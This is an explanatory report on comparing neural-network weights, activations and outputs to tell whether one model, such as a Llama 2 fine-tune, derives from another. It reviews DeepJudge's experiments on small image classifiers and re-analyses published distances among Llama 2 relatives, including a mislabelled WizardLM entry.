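# Comparing model weights to detect whether one AI model derives from another

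## Weights, derivation and distance

Weight comparison is a way to find out whether one AI model derives from another. A neural network, the kind of program behind language models such as Llama and Qwen, uses a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the network performs well. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can download the model, train it further and release the result under a new name. The new model starts from the old model's weights, so a small distance between the two sets of weights looks like evidence of descent. Researchers disagree about how good that evidence is, because further training sometimes barely changes the weights and sometimes changes them by more than the difference between two unrelated models.

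Several groups want to know whether one model derives from another. Publishers want to enforce their licences, some of which forbid commercial use, against people who fine-tune a model and pass it off as their own, the problem that *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) addresses. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) point out in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that courts may have to settle disputes in which each party claims that the other built on its model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) discuss independent auditors who want to track published models through their copies. Buyers also have a stake, because companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese models in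 American business.

Documentation often doesn't show whether one model derives from another. Hugging Face, a company that runs a public repository of nearly three million models, lets uploaders name a parent model in an optional field that nobody verifies, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models there document no parent. A file hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file, can identify exact copies because identical files give the same hash. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, which doesn't show how small the change was, so hashes can't link a model to its parent after even one more step of training.

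### What a model file contains

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by matrices (tables of weights), applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model that appears throughout this research, has about seven billion weights in 32 layers of identical design. Each matrix in a layer has a fixed role. Some are used for attention, which relates each word to the others in the text, and others belong to a block that then processes each word's position separately.

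In Hugging Face's *safetensors*, a widely used format for storing model weights, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header lists each matrix's name, number format, shape and byte position, and the rest of the file is the raw numbers. A seven-billion-weight model takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, but its header takes up only kilobytes, so an examiner can check whether two models' matrices have matching shapes before downloading either model.

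### Why separate training runs end in different places

Before training, a developer fills the matrices with random numbers. The training program then repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its error and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Many different sets of weights do the same job about equally well, and the set a training run reaches depends on its random starting numbers.

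Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, showed this with image classifiers. They trained networks of the same design on the same 50,000 small images, starting each network from different random weights. The networks reached similar accuracy, but the weights of any two runs pointed in essentially unrelated directions, while snapshots from one run stayed largely similar. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports a matching result from a different test. Along the straight line between the weights of two networks with different random starts, the error rises and then falls, so the two networks are in separate low-error regions.

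Those are small networks. For language models, Zhu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-weight models on the same text, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and their statistical tests gave the scattered values expected from unrelated models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes preferences for particular tokens that come from a model's random starting weights and remain detectable throughout training.

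### What counts as derivation

Derivation means starting a model's training from some or all of another model's weights instead of from random numbers. Zhu and colleagues define its opposite, independence, by writing a finished model as θ = A(θ⁰), where θ⁰ is the starting weights and A is everything done to them afterwards, including the training data, the order of the batches and the random choices made during training. They treat only θ⁰ as random. Two models are independent if their starting weights are independent, even when both developers used the same data. If the second model is θ₂ = A(θ₁), it is not independent of the first, however much training A includes.

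The most common form of derivation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a short period of further training on example inputs and desired outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods can change every weight. LoRA uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original matrices and learns a small correction to some of them. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction is a product BA, where B has 4,096 rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 8, the developer trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Once the developer adds the correction, the new matrix W + BA differs from W by a matrix of rank at most r. Horwitz and colleagues use this property to recognise models related through LoRA.

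Continued pretraining takes far longer and uses large amounts of ordinary text. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 through the programming model Code Llama. Zhu and colleagues put the additional training at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of what Llama 2 received. Developers also combine methods. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor made a coding model from an existing general-purpose model by continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the starting model was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after users spotted references to it. It also reports that a Cursor vice president said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. Composer 2 is still derived from Kimi K2.5 under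 the definition above, which does not depend on that proportion.

Other forms of derivation change the model's structure or its number of parents. In pruning, a developer removes layers or internal units and usually trains what remains. Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 models this way from Llama 3.1 8B. Merging combines the matrices of several models, often fine-tuned versions of one base B, by a formula such as W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B), where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each fine-tuned model contributes. A merged model has several parents and may have had no training of its own. Quantization also involves no training, but the copy still inherits the original's weights, stored with fewer bits each.

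### Why distillation is different

Distillation is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student may learn to answer much like the teacher, but distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights. A student whose weights start as random numbers is therefore independent of its teacher in the sense used here. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also treat such a student as independent, even if it reproduces the teacher's outputs perfectly.

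A model's name can mislead about where its weights came from. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a series of models called DeepSeek-R1-Distill, after its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B began as Llama 3.1 8B. That makes it a Llama derivative by weights. Comparing its weights with R1's should show no sign of derivation, although its distilled behaviour came from R1.

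The distinction matters for licences, which can cover more than weights. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama, or with Llama's outputs, to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. A developer could break that term by distillation alone, and comparing weights would not reveal it.

### Two measures of distance

To compare two models, an examiner lists the weights of each in the same order. The L2 distance between the two lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights, which extends ordinary straight-line distance to many dimensions.

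L2(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

Weight cosine similarity instead measures the angle between two models' lists of weights. It multiplies corresponding weights, adds the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both lists, where the length of a list a is ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + …).

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Four invented weights are enough to show how the measures behave:

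| Model | Weights | L2 distance from reference | Cosine with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lightly fine-tuned copy | 0.41, −0.21, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.9996 |
| Independent model | 0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Reference, every weight doubled | 0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Reference, weights reordered | −0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.86 | −0.48 |

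The fine-tuned copy is close to the original by both L2 distance and cosine similarity, and the independent model is far from it by both. Doubling every weight in the copy would increase its L2 distance from the original but leave the cosine similarity unchanged, because cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while L2 distance also depends on its size.

Real models can give equally clear figures. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed, quantized copy of the language model Mistral 7B with the original and found a cosine of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool doesn't need the whole files, because it estimates the cosine from about half a million weights per kind of matrix, sampled at identical positions in both models.

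Published L2 figures need more care, because researchers compute them differently and a cut-off from one work can't be applied directly to another. Horwitz and colleagues average the distance over a network's layers, while Zhu and colleagues sum it, which gives a number 32 times as large for a 32-layer model.

Both measures give the same distance from a to b as from b to a, so a small value is equally consistent with the suspect deriving from the reference, the reference deriving from the suspect, or both deriving from a common ancestor. For example, Vicuna 7B v1.5 and Orca 2 7B are both fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and neither derives from the other. To establish an order, an examiner needs further evidence, such as reliable records. Horwitz and colleagues use the number of extreme values in the weights, which in their experiments rose during general pretraining and fell during specialised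 fine-tuning, but they must already know which kind of training each model had. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities that models assign to texts instead of their weights, because a child model inherits its parent's good fit to the parent's training examples.

### The threshold rule

In the simplest test, the examiner computes the parameter shift, which is the size of the difference between the suspect model's weights and the reference model's. If the shift is below a fixed threshold, the examiner classifies the suspect as derived from the reference. The test relies on the assumption that models fine-tuned from the reference stay closer to it than models with other origins.

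Such a rule makes a false accusation when an independent model's distance falls below the threshold, and it misses a derivation when a descendant's distance lies above it. In the four-number example, any threshold between 0.02 and 0.71 correctly classifies both the fine-tuned copy and the independent model. But no fixed threshold works when the distances of descendants and independent models overlap, as they would if long further training had moved another descendant to a distance of 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would miss that descendant, while a threshold of 1 would catch it but also wrongly classify the independent model as derived.

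Where they do not overlap, the choice of threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst failure. Their tool combines several measures into a probability, reports derivation only at 0.90 or above, and treats anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as inconclusive. Thakur and Khoury use a similarity score instead of a distance, and set the threshold at the highest score that any known independent model reached against the reference.

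To apply the rule, the examiner must also have white-box access, meaning access to both sets of weights. With black-box access, typically through a paid online service, an outsider can only send inputs and read outputs. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) divides white-box methods into those that only read the weights and those that also run the model.

Subtracting one model's weights from another's requires both models to have the same number of layers and matrices of the same shape. Llama 3.2 3B does not meet this condition with its own parent, so a mismatch is not evidence of independence. OpenLLaMA has the same shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it separately, so matching shapes are not evidence of derivation either. Corresponding weights must also be in the same positions. In the last row of the table, the reference model's own numbers, in a different order, are further from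 the reference than the independent model's numbers are. In a real network, a developer can reorder a layer's internal units without changing what the network computes.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* rejects the threshold rule because people who want to hide a model's origin may withhold its weights, and because the parameter shift among published relatives of Llama 2 was large for some true descendants and small for others.

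## Controlled experiments with small networks

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* attributes the idea of measuring parameter shift to earlier research on much smaller networks, where the results were far more favourable. In *Copy, Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepJudge, a toolkit that compares two networks to determine whether one is a copy of the other. In their experiments, it completely separated fine-tuned and pruned copies from independent models.

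None of DeepJudge's six measures compares weights, so those results do not show that weight distance works. Thakur and Khoury later found that simple weight distances also separate undisguised copies of small networks from independent models.

### What DeepJudge measures

When a network processes an input, each internal unit, or neuron, outputs a number called an activation. Four of DeepJudge's measures compare activations. The examiner runs both networks on the same test inputs and compares each neuron's activations in the reference model with those of the neuron in the same position in the suspect model. This requires white-box access.

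The neuron output distance (NOD) is the average difference between two such neurons over a set T of test inputs. If φ(x) is the reference neuron's output for an input x, φ̂(x) is the suspect neuron's output and |T| is the number of inputs, then:

NOD = (1/|T|) Σ |φ(x) − φ̂(x)|

The layer output distance is the L2 distance between a whole layer's outputs in the two networks, again averaged over the test inputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and for one input they output 3 and 1 in the reference model but 0 and 5 in the suspect. The neuron output distances are 3 and 4, and the layer output distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The other two white-box measures record only whether each neuron's output exceeds a set level, and count how often this differs between the two networks.

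Activation distances depend on the inputs as well as the weights. For example, a neuron that computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ and one that computes 2x₁ + 5x₂ both output 2 for the input (1, 0), but they output 5 and 7 for (1, 1). Chen and colleagues therefore constructed inputs to reveal such differences. For each neuron, their program takes an ordinary example, such as a photograph, and repeatedly alters it to raise that neuron's output in the reference model. The target is based on the neuron's highest output on the training data. A copy should respond to these inputs much as the reference model does, while an independent model should respond differently.

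DeepJudge's other two measures need only black-box access. They use adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs changed slightly so that the reference model misclassifies them. The robustness distance is the difference between the two networks' accuracy on these inputs. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares the probabilities the networks assign to the possible answers.

### From control models to a verdict

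To set a threshold, the examiner trains a group of independent models with the same design as the reference model and measures how far each one is from it. A statistical procedure, the one-tailed t-test, then gives a lower bound LB for these distances at 99% confidence. The threshold τ is the bound multiplied by a factor α:

τ = α × LB

Chen and colleagues set α at 0.6 for the white-box measures and 0.9 for the black-box ones. For each measure, a distance at or below that measure's threshold counts as one vote for "copy". DeepJudge classifies the suspect as a copy if more than half of the available measures result in such a vote.

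On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, independent models trained on the reference model's own images, but from different random starting weights, had an average NOD of 3.09. Independent models trained on other images from the collection averaged 3.21. The published threshold of 1.79 is 0.6 times the lower bound, which implies a lower bound of about 2.98. Copies that had lost 60% of their weights to pruning averaged 0.62, far below the threshold. They were also below the thresholds for the other three white-box measures, so all four votes were for "copy". The independent models received no votes for "copy".

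The 99% confidence level gives less protection against false accusations than it seems to. The bound of 2.98 is close to the averages of 3.09 and 3.21, which suggests that it is a lower bound on the average distance of independent models, not on the distance of any single model. Distances for the models trained on the same images had a standard deviation of 0.30, so it would not be unusual for an independent model to fall below the bound, at 2.9 for example. Most of the protection comes from multiplying the bound by 0.6, which puts the threshold more than four standard deviations below those models' average.

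Chen and colleagues write that the false positive rate, the share of independent models wrongly classified as copies, rises as α decreases, but their formula implies that it falls. In the CIFAR-10 example, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.2 would lower the threshold from 2.68 to 0.60. A lower threshold means fewer false positives and more missed copies. A threshold of 0.60 would miss the typical heavily pruned copy, whose distance on this measure is 0.62.

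### Results on four datasets

The experiments covered more than 300 networks and four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, photographs from 100 classes of the ImageNet collection, and recordings of single spoken words. The reference models had between about 108,000 and 34 million weights. Llama 2 7B has about 200 times as many weights as the largest of them.

Chen and colleagues trained each reference model on half of the training data and then made copies of it in four ways. They fine-tuned only the last layer, fine-tuned all the layers, or gave the last layer new random weights before training the whole network. They also pruned copies by removing the 20% or 60% of individual weights closest to zero, and then fine-tuned what remained. They repeated each treatment six times. For comparison, they trained 12 independent models on the reference model's half of the data and 12 on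 the other half. The average neuron output distances were:

| Model | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | Spoken words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, last layer fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy, all layers fine-tuned | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Copy, last layer reset, all layers trained | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Copy, 20% pruned | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Copy, 60% pruned | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
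| *Threshold* | 0.45 | 1.79 | 3.48 | 0.29 |
| Independent, same data | 0.77 | 3.09 | 6.55 | 0.49 |
| Independent, other data | 0.79 | 3.21 | 6.25 | 0.48 |

The zeros are expected, because fine-tuning only the last layer leaves the outputs of every earlier layer unchanged. Resetting the last layer and retraining the photograph classifier cut its accuracy from 74.4% to 53.3%, but its average NOD was 0.03, compared with more than 6 for independent models. The gap was narrowest on the digits, where the copies with a reset last layer averaged 0.31 and the nearest group of independent models averaged 0.77.

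All six measures reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 1. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy is closer to the reference model than a randomly chosen independent model is. A value of 1 means some threshold classifies every tested model correctly.

Chen and colleagues use "copy" more broadly than "derivation", to include networks that an outsider distils from the reference model. On CIFAR-10, networks produced by one distillation method had an average robustness distance of 0.715, compared with about 0.92 for ordinary independent models. The threshold was 0.816, so DeepJudge classified the distilled networks as copies. With the white-box factor of 0.6, the threshold would have been about 0.54 and this measure would have missed them. These networks inherited no weights, so a positive result from the black-box measures does not specifically indicate derivation.

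### Copies that changed more

In the main experiments, the fine-tuning used a small amount of data from the reference model's own task, so the copies were unlikely to change much. When Chen and colleagues used more fine-tuning data or a higher learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the white-box measures stayed fairly stable while the black-box measures rose clearly. Heavier pruning raised all the measures faster than additional fine-tuning data did.

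They also tested one change of task, replacing the last layer of a CIFAR-10 model and fine-tuning the whole network to recognise five classes of digits in photographs of house numbers. The copies had an average NOD of 0.85, still below the threshold of 1.79, and all four white-box measures gave the correct result. The black-box measures could not be used because the two networks had different sets of output classes.

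*DeepTaster* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports a less favourable test of DeepJudge's white-box measures on another image classifier, ResNet18. DeepJudge identified every copy made by light fine-tuning or pruning, both at a learning rate of 0.00005. It identified none of the copies retrained from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits at a learning rate of 0.1, even though the lowest 30% of the layers stayed frozen. Those copies fell below the threshold on two of the four measures, one short of the majority needed to identify a copy. Both the task and the learning rate differed from the successful cases, so the test does not show which one caused the failure.

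A different threshold would not have fixed every measure. On one of them, the retrained copies had an average distance of 0.031 from the reference model, compared with 0.016 for networks trained from scratch on an unrelated image collection and 0.005 for networks trained from scratch on parts of CIFAR-10. The true descendants were therefore further away, on average, than both groups of independent models. Two of the four measures kept the averages in the right order.

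A person who knows the test inputs can also train a copy to respond differently to them. When Chen and colleagues did this to CIFAR-10 copies, the average NOD rose to 3.11, about the same as for an independent model, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 71.9%. Only two of the four white-box measures still indicated a copy. This was short of a majority, so the copies were classified correctly only because both black-box measures also indicated copying.

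### The cost of control models

DeepJudge's thresholds depend on independent models that the examiner trains. Chen and colleagues could train 24 per dataset because their networks were small. They assumed the reference model's owner would supply the training data and the details of the method, but an outside examiner of a commercial language model usually has neither.

Training the control models would be very expensive, even for the owner. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), pretraining Olmo 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, took about 1.05 million hours of graphics processor time. At $2 an hour, the price used in *Olmo 3* (2025), one such run costs about $2.1 million, and 24 control models would cost about $50 million.

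Using independent models that other developers have already published is cheaper than training control models, but few have the right design. Thakur and Khoury found seven to compare with Llama 2 7B. Such a small group limits the strength of the statistical evidence, which is measured by a p-value. This is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the suspect model is independent. With n control models, this kind of comparison cannot give a p-value below 1/(n + 1), even when the suspect is more similar to the reference model than every control is. Seven controls give a minimum of 0.125, and 24 give 0.04. Adding fine-tuned versions of the same seven models would not help, because models with a common ancestor are not independent samples. Zhu and colleagues avoid using control models by calculating a p-value from the two models' weights, without repeating any training.

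## Raw distances among published Llama 2 relatives

Weight distance gave less clear results on published language models. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues compared 14 models with Llama 2 7B. They used the results to reject the threshold rule and argue for their own method, in which a publisher implants a secret response in a model before releasing it.

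The figures support the narrower conclusion that a single distance cut-off correctly classifies almost every model in the comparison. The only derivative further from Llama 2 than the independent models is Llemma, which had far more additional training than ordinary fine-tuning involves.

### Fourteen models and four measures

Three of the 14 models are independent of Llama 2 but have a very similar design: Meta's first LLaMA, Amber from the open research project LLM360, and XGen from Salesforce. Xu and colleagues list the other 11 as derivatives of Llama 2, three made with LoRA and eight with SFT. Most of these are chat assistants or models specialized for mathematics, programming or finance.

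They measured parameter shift in four ways:

- **Weights:** the L2 distance between the two models' weights, averaged across all layers.
- **Activations:** the L2 distance between the outputs of the models' internal layers, also averaged across all layers.
- **Logits:** the L2 distance between the raw scores that the models give to each possible next token, before the models convert those scores into probabilities.
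- **JSD:** the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two models' outputs.

Only the weight distance can be computed from the model files alone. For the other measures, the researchers ran every model on one sentence, beginning "This is a test message", whereas DeepJudge uses many purpose-built inputs.

The table below gives all the results, in order of weight distance. The JSD figures are in millionths.

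| Model | Listed origin | Weights | Activations | Logits | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT Forecaster | Llama 2, LoRA | 0.687 | 675 | 167 | 20 |
| Nous-Hermes | Llama 2, SFT | 1.53 | 220 | 407 | 0.3 |
| WizardMath | Llama 2, SFT | 2.10 | 221 | 180 | 1 |
| LoRA-assemble | Llama 2, LoRA | 2.45 | 294 | 213 | 0.3 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Llama 2, SFT | 4.15 | 226 | 620 | 13 |
| Orca 2 | Llama 2, SFT | 5.73 | 555 | 651 | 16 |
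| Instruction-lora | Llama 2, LoRA | 9.14 | 264 | 630 | 0.9 |
| WizardLM | Llama 2, SFT | 82.8 | 2,920 | 1,000 | 20 |
| WizardCoder-Python | Llama 2, SFT | 89.6 | 1,420 | 274 | 2 |
| Code Llama | Llama 2, SFT | 93.3 | 2,280 | 582 | 2 |
| XGen | *Independent* | 115 | 2,890 | 618 | 18 |
| LLaMA (first version) | *Independent* | 121 | 1,010 | 751 | 3 |
| Amber | *Independent* | 145 | 4,670 | 25,900 | 4 |
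| Llemma | Llama 2, SFT | 189 | 3,980 | 504 | 0.3 |

Seven derivatives are within a weight distance of 10 from Llama 2, and every other model is at least 82.8 away. The most distant of the seven is a LoRA model, so LoRA did not always change the weights less than SFT did.

The label "SFT" covers two very different amounts of training. Vicuna, Orca 2, Nous-Hermes and WizardMath had ordinary SFT, while Code Llama and Llemma had continued pretraining, which is why they moved so far. Xu and colleagues say their findings echo *Language Models are Super Mario*, in which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that SFT usually changes individual weights by no more than 0.002, while continued pretraining quickly produces changes of around 0.03. This suggests that the size of the shift depends largely on how much further training a model has had.

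### What different cut-offs would do

Taking the origins as listed, five possible cut-offs on weight distance give these results:

| Cut-off | Derivatives identified (of 11) | Independent models wrongly accused (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 118 | 10 | 1 |
| 150 | 10 | 3 |
| 190 | 11 | 3 |

Any cut-off between 93.3 and 115 identifies 10 of the 11 derivatives without flagging an independent model. A cut-off above 189 would also identify Llemma, the remaining derivative, but would flag all three independent models. No cut-off classifies all 14 models correctly, so Xu and colleagues are right that the rule can fail.

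The overlap is limited. Pairing each of the 11 derivatives with each of the three independent models gives 33 pairs, and in 30 of them the derivative is closer to Llama 2 than the independent model is. The three exceptions all involve Llemma. The AUC is therefore 30/33, or about 0.91, compared with 1 for DeepJudge's measures on small networks.

The safety margin depends on which derivatives an examiner wants to catch. A cut-off of 100 is only 7% above Code Llama's distance and 13% below XGen's, so a modest change in either model could have caused an error. A cut-off of 30 would miss Code Llama and its relatives but is more than three times the largest distance in the close group and about a quarter of the distance to the nearest independent model.

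### A model with the wrong parent

WizardLM is the only model in the table that had ordinary fine-tuning and still appears to have moved far from Llama 2. WizardCoder-Python was also fine-tuned, but from Code Llama, which accounts for most of its distance from Llama 2. If brief fine-tuning could move Llama 2's weights by 82.8, even a low cut-off would miss some ordinary derivatives.

But WizardLM 7B does not derive from Llama 2. Its developers' documentation, *WizardLM* (2023), describes fine-tuning the first LLaMA for three passes over 70,000 examples. The document dates from April 2023, and Meta released Llama 2 that July. OSAI Index's *WizardLM*, an entry in an independent index of AI models' openness, also lists LLaMA-7B as the base model.

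*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a weight cosine similarity of 0.9989 between WizardLM and the first LLaMA. The similarity between Llama 2 and the first LLaMA was only 0.0151, so a close copy of one cannot also be a close copy of the other.

The confusion may come from later models with similar names. WizardLMTeam's *WizardLM 13B V1.2* describes a larger model that the same developers did train from Llama 2.

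Even with the parent corrected, 82.8 is too small to be WizardLM's distance from Llama 2. The first LLaMA is 121 from Llama 2, and no model in the close group is more than 9.14 from its parent. If WizardLM is also within 9.14 of the first LLaMA, its distance from Llama 2 must be between about 112 and 130 by the triangle inequality.

The likely explanation is that the researchers did not measure a complete model. To comply with LLaMA's licence, WizardLM's developers published only the differences, or deltas, between their weights and LLaMA's, so users had to obtain LLaMA separately and add the deltas to it. In *wizardLM 7B HF*, TheBlokeAI describes doing this to produce a usable copy. A replica of the developers' model card in *Wizard Models* calls the release "delta weights", and OSAI Index describes the repository used in the comparison the same way.

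A rough calculation gives almost the published figure. The distance between two models depends on the lengths of their weight vectors and the angle between them:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos(a, b)

If the first LLaMA and Llama 2 have weight vectors of equal length n, their distance of 121 and cosine of 0.0151 give 121² = 2n²(1 − 0.0151), so n ≈ 86. The WizardLM deltas are all close to zero because fine-tuning changed LLaMA very little. Subtracting them from Llama 2's weights leaves those weights nearly unchanged, so the "distance" should be close to Llama 2's own length, about 86, and the published figure is 82.8.

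This is an inference, but the other measures are consistent with it. WizardLM's logits were further from Llama 2's than those of any other model except Amber, and its JSD tied for the highest, as one might expect from a file that does not work as a language model. The June 2024 conference version has the same row.

Removing WizardLM barely changes the overall score. A cut-off of 100 now identifies nine of ten derivatives, and 27 of 30 pairs are in the right order, for an AUC of 0.90. The correction has more effect on how to interpret the large distances. The only derivatives further than 10 from Llama 2 are now Code Llama and two of its descendants, WizardCoder-Python and Llemma, so there is no longer an example of ordinary fine-tuning alone moving a model far from Llama 2.

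### Activations and outputs

The three measures that require running the models did worse than weight distance. The last column below shows how many derivatives each measure can identify with a cut-off low enough that no model is wrongly labeled a derivative.

| Measure | Pairs in the right order, as published (of 33) | Pairs in the right order, without WizardLM (of 30) | Derivatives identified with no false accusation, without WizardLM (of 10) |
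|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Logits | 28 | 27 | 7 |
| Activations | 27 | 26 | 7 |
| JSD | 23 | 23 | 7 |

Without WizardLM, comparing logits orders as many pairs correctly as comparing weights. It still identifies fewer derivatives, because its errors are spread over three models, while those from comparing weights are concentrated in one. The logits of Vicuna, Orca 2 and Instruction-lora are all slightly further from Llama 2's than XGen's are.

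Those three models are easy to identify from their weights, which are all within 10 of Llama 2's. FinGPT Forecaster has the smallest weight distance in the table but, together with WizardLM, the largest JSD. A small change in weights can noticeably change a model's answers, which is usually why people fine-tune models. Llemma has the opposite pattern, with the largest weight distance of all but logits closer to Llama 2's than those of any independent model.

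Comparing activations fails on different models than comparing logits does. The first LLaMA has an activation distance of 1,010, which is lower than those of Code Llama, WizardCoder-Python and Llemma. An examiner who relied on activations would therefore have more trouble tracing the Code Llama family to Llama 2 than one who relied on weights.

The JSD results are hard to interpret. JSD is normally zero for identical outputs and grows as outputs diverge, but Xu and colleagues write that higher numbers indicate a larger shift for every measure except JSD. On the published table, JSD has an AUC of 0.70 if higher values mean a larger shift and 0.30, which is worse than guessing, if lower values do. The scale is also unclear. JSD usually ranges from 0 to about 1, but even independent models have distances of only a few millionths, which suggests that the calculation included a further division,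 perhaps by vocabulary size.

A single test sentence is weak evidence for any of these measures. A different sentence would produce different activations and logits, and the table doesn't show how much the ranking would change. Models may also split the same sentence into different tokens, in which case comparing activations position by position means comparing responses to different pieces of text. The poor results are therefore not much evidence of how activation measures would perform with a larger and better chosen set of inputs, such as DeepJudge's.

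### How much the comparison can support

The weight distances do not depend on a test sentence, but they come from very few models, only three of which are independent. Under the formula for control models given earlier, three controls cannot produce a p-value below 0.25. Three models are also too few to show that false accusations are rare at a cut-off of 100, even though none occurred. If the true false positive rate were 63%, the test would still wrongly flag none of the three about 5% of the time.

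The derivatives are also not a random sample. WizardCoder-Python and Llemma both inherited the weight changes from Code Llama's training, so the three large distances are not independent measurements of how far long training moves a model.

The cut-off of 100 also benefits from hindsight, because it was chosen by looking at the same models it classifies. An examiner who had seen only the seven close derivatives and the three independent models might reasonably have set the cut-off halfway between the two groups, at about 62, and would then have failed to identify Code Llama, WizardCoder-Python and Llemma as derivatives.

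DeepJudge's formula avoids this problem by setting the cut-off from independent models alone. Their distances of 115, 121 and 145 average 127 and have a 99% lower bound of about 63. Multiplying that bound by DeepJudge's white-box factor of 0.6 gives a cut-off of about 38. This would identify all seven derivatives that had ordinary fine-tuning, miss the three in the Code Llama family and flag none of the independent models. Seven out of ten is a fairer estimate of what an examiner would have achieved with a rule fixed in advance than nine out of ten, the best result available with hindsight.

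A cut-off that works here may not work for other models, because raw distance depends on the size of the weights as well as their direction. The weight vectors of unrelated models, a and b, are nearly perpendicular, so the distance between them is about √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). If Llama 2's weight vector has a length of about 86, as estimated above, an independent model with weights half as large would be at a distance of √(86² + 43²), or about 96. A cut-off of 100 would wrongly classify that model as a derivative.

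The description of the weight measure leaves another uncertainty. "Averaged across all layers" could mean calculating one distance for each of Llama 2's 32 large layers, or one for each matrix inside them. Each large layer contains seven main matrices, and the choice can change which of two models appears closer. Suppose one model's training moves all seven matrices by 4, and another's moves two matrices by 10 and leaves the rest alone:

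| Invented model | One distance for the whole layer | Average over the seven matrices |
|---|---|---|
| All seven matrices move by 4 | √(7 × 4²) = 10.6 | 4.0 |
| Two matrices move by 10 | √(2 × 10²) = 14.1 | 2.9 |

The first model is closer to the original by one calculation and further away by the other. An ambiguity of this size is unlikely to affect the seven close derivatives, because the nearest independent model is more than 12 times as far from Llama 2 as the furthest of them. It could affect the much narrower gap between Code Llama at 93.3 and XGen at 115.

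### What fails

The project page for *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* states the conclusion more broadly than the table supports, saying that "the weights are not comparable" even when the suspect's owner publishes them. The table shows only that a fixed cut-off on raw distance fails when a descendant has had very long further training. No useful cut-off would detect Llemma, and one that detected Code Llama and WizardCoder-Python would be uncomfortably close to the independent models. But after ordinary fine-tuning, raw distance separated every correctly labelled derivative from every independent model by a wide margin. The researchers also object that an owner may withhold the weights, but this applies to any method that needs them.

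Other calculations on the same weights, such as the p-value test by Zhu and colleagues, may still reveal a relationship where raw distance fails. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, covers another method, MDIR, which works out which weights in two models correspond and calculates a p-value. The survey describes MDIR as more reliable after large-scale continued pretraining. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared spectral features, which summarise the structure of weight matrices. They reported a clear separation between related and unrelated models, including models with different numbers of layers.

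## Why further training moves weights by such different amounts

In the comparison of Llama 2's relatives, the fine-tuning behind Vicuna moved the weights by 4.15, while the training behind Llemma moved them by 189. Most of the difference comes from the learning rate and the number of training steps. Weight decay, rounding and the choice of which matrices to train also affect the distance.

### A single training step

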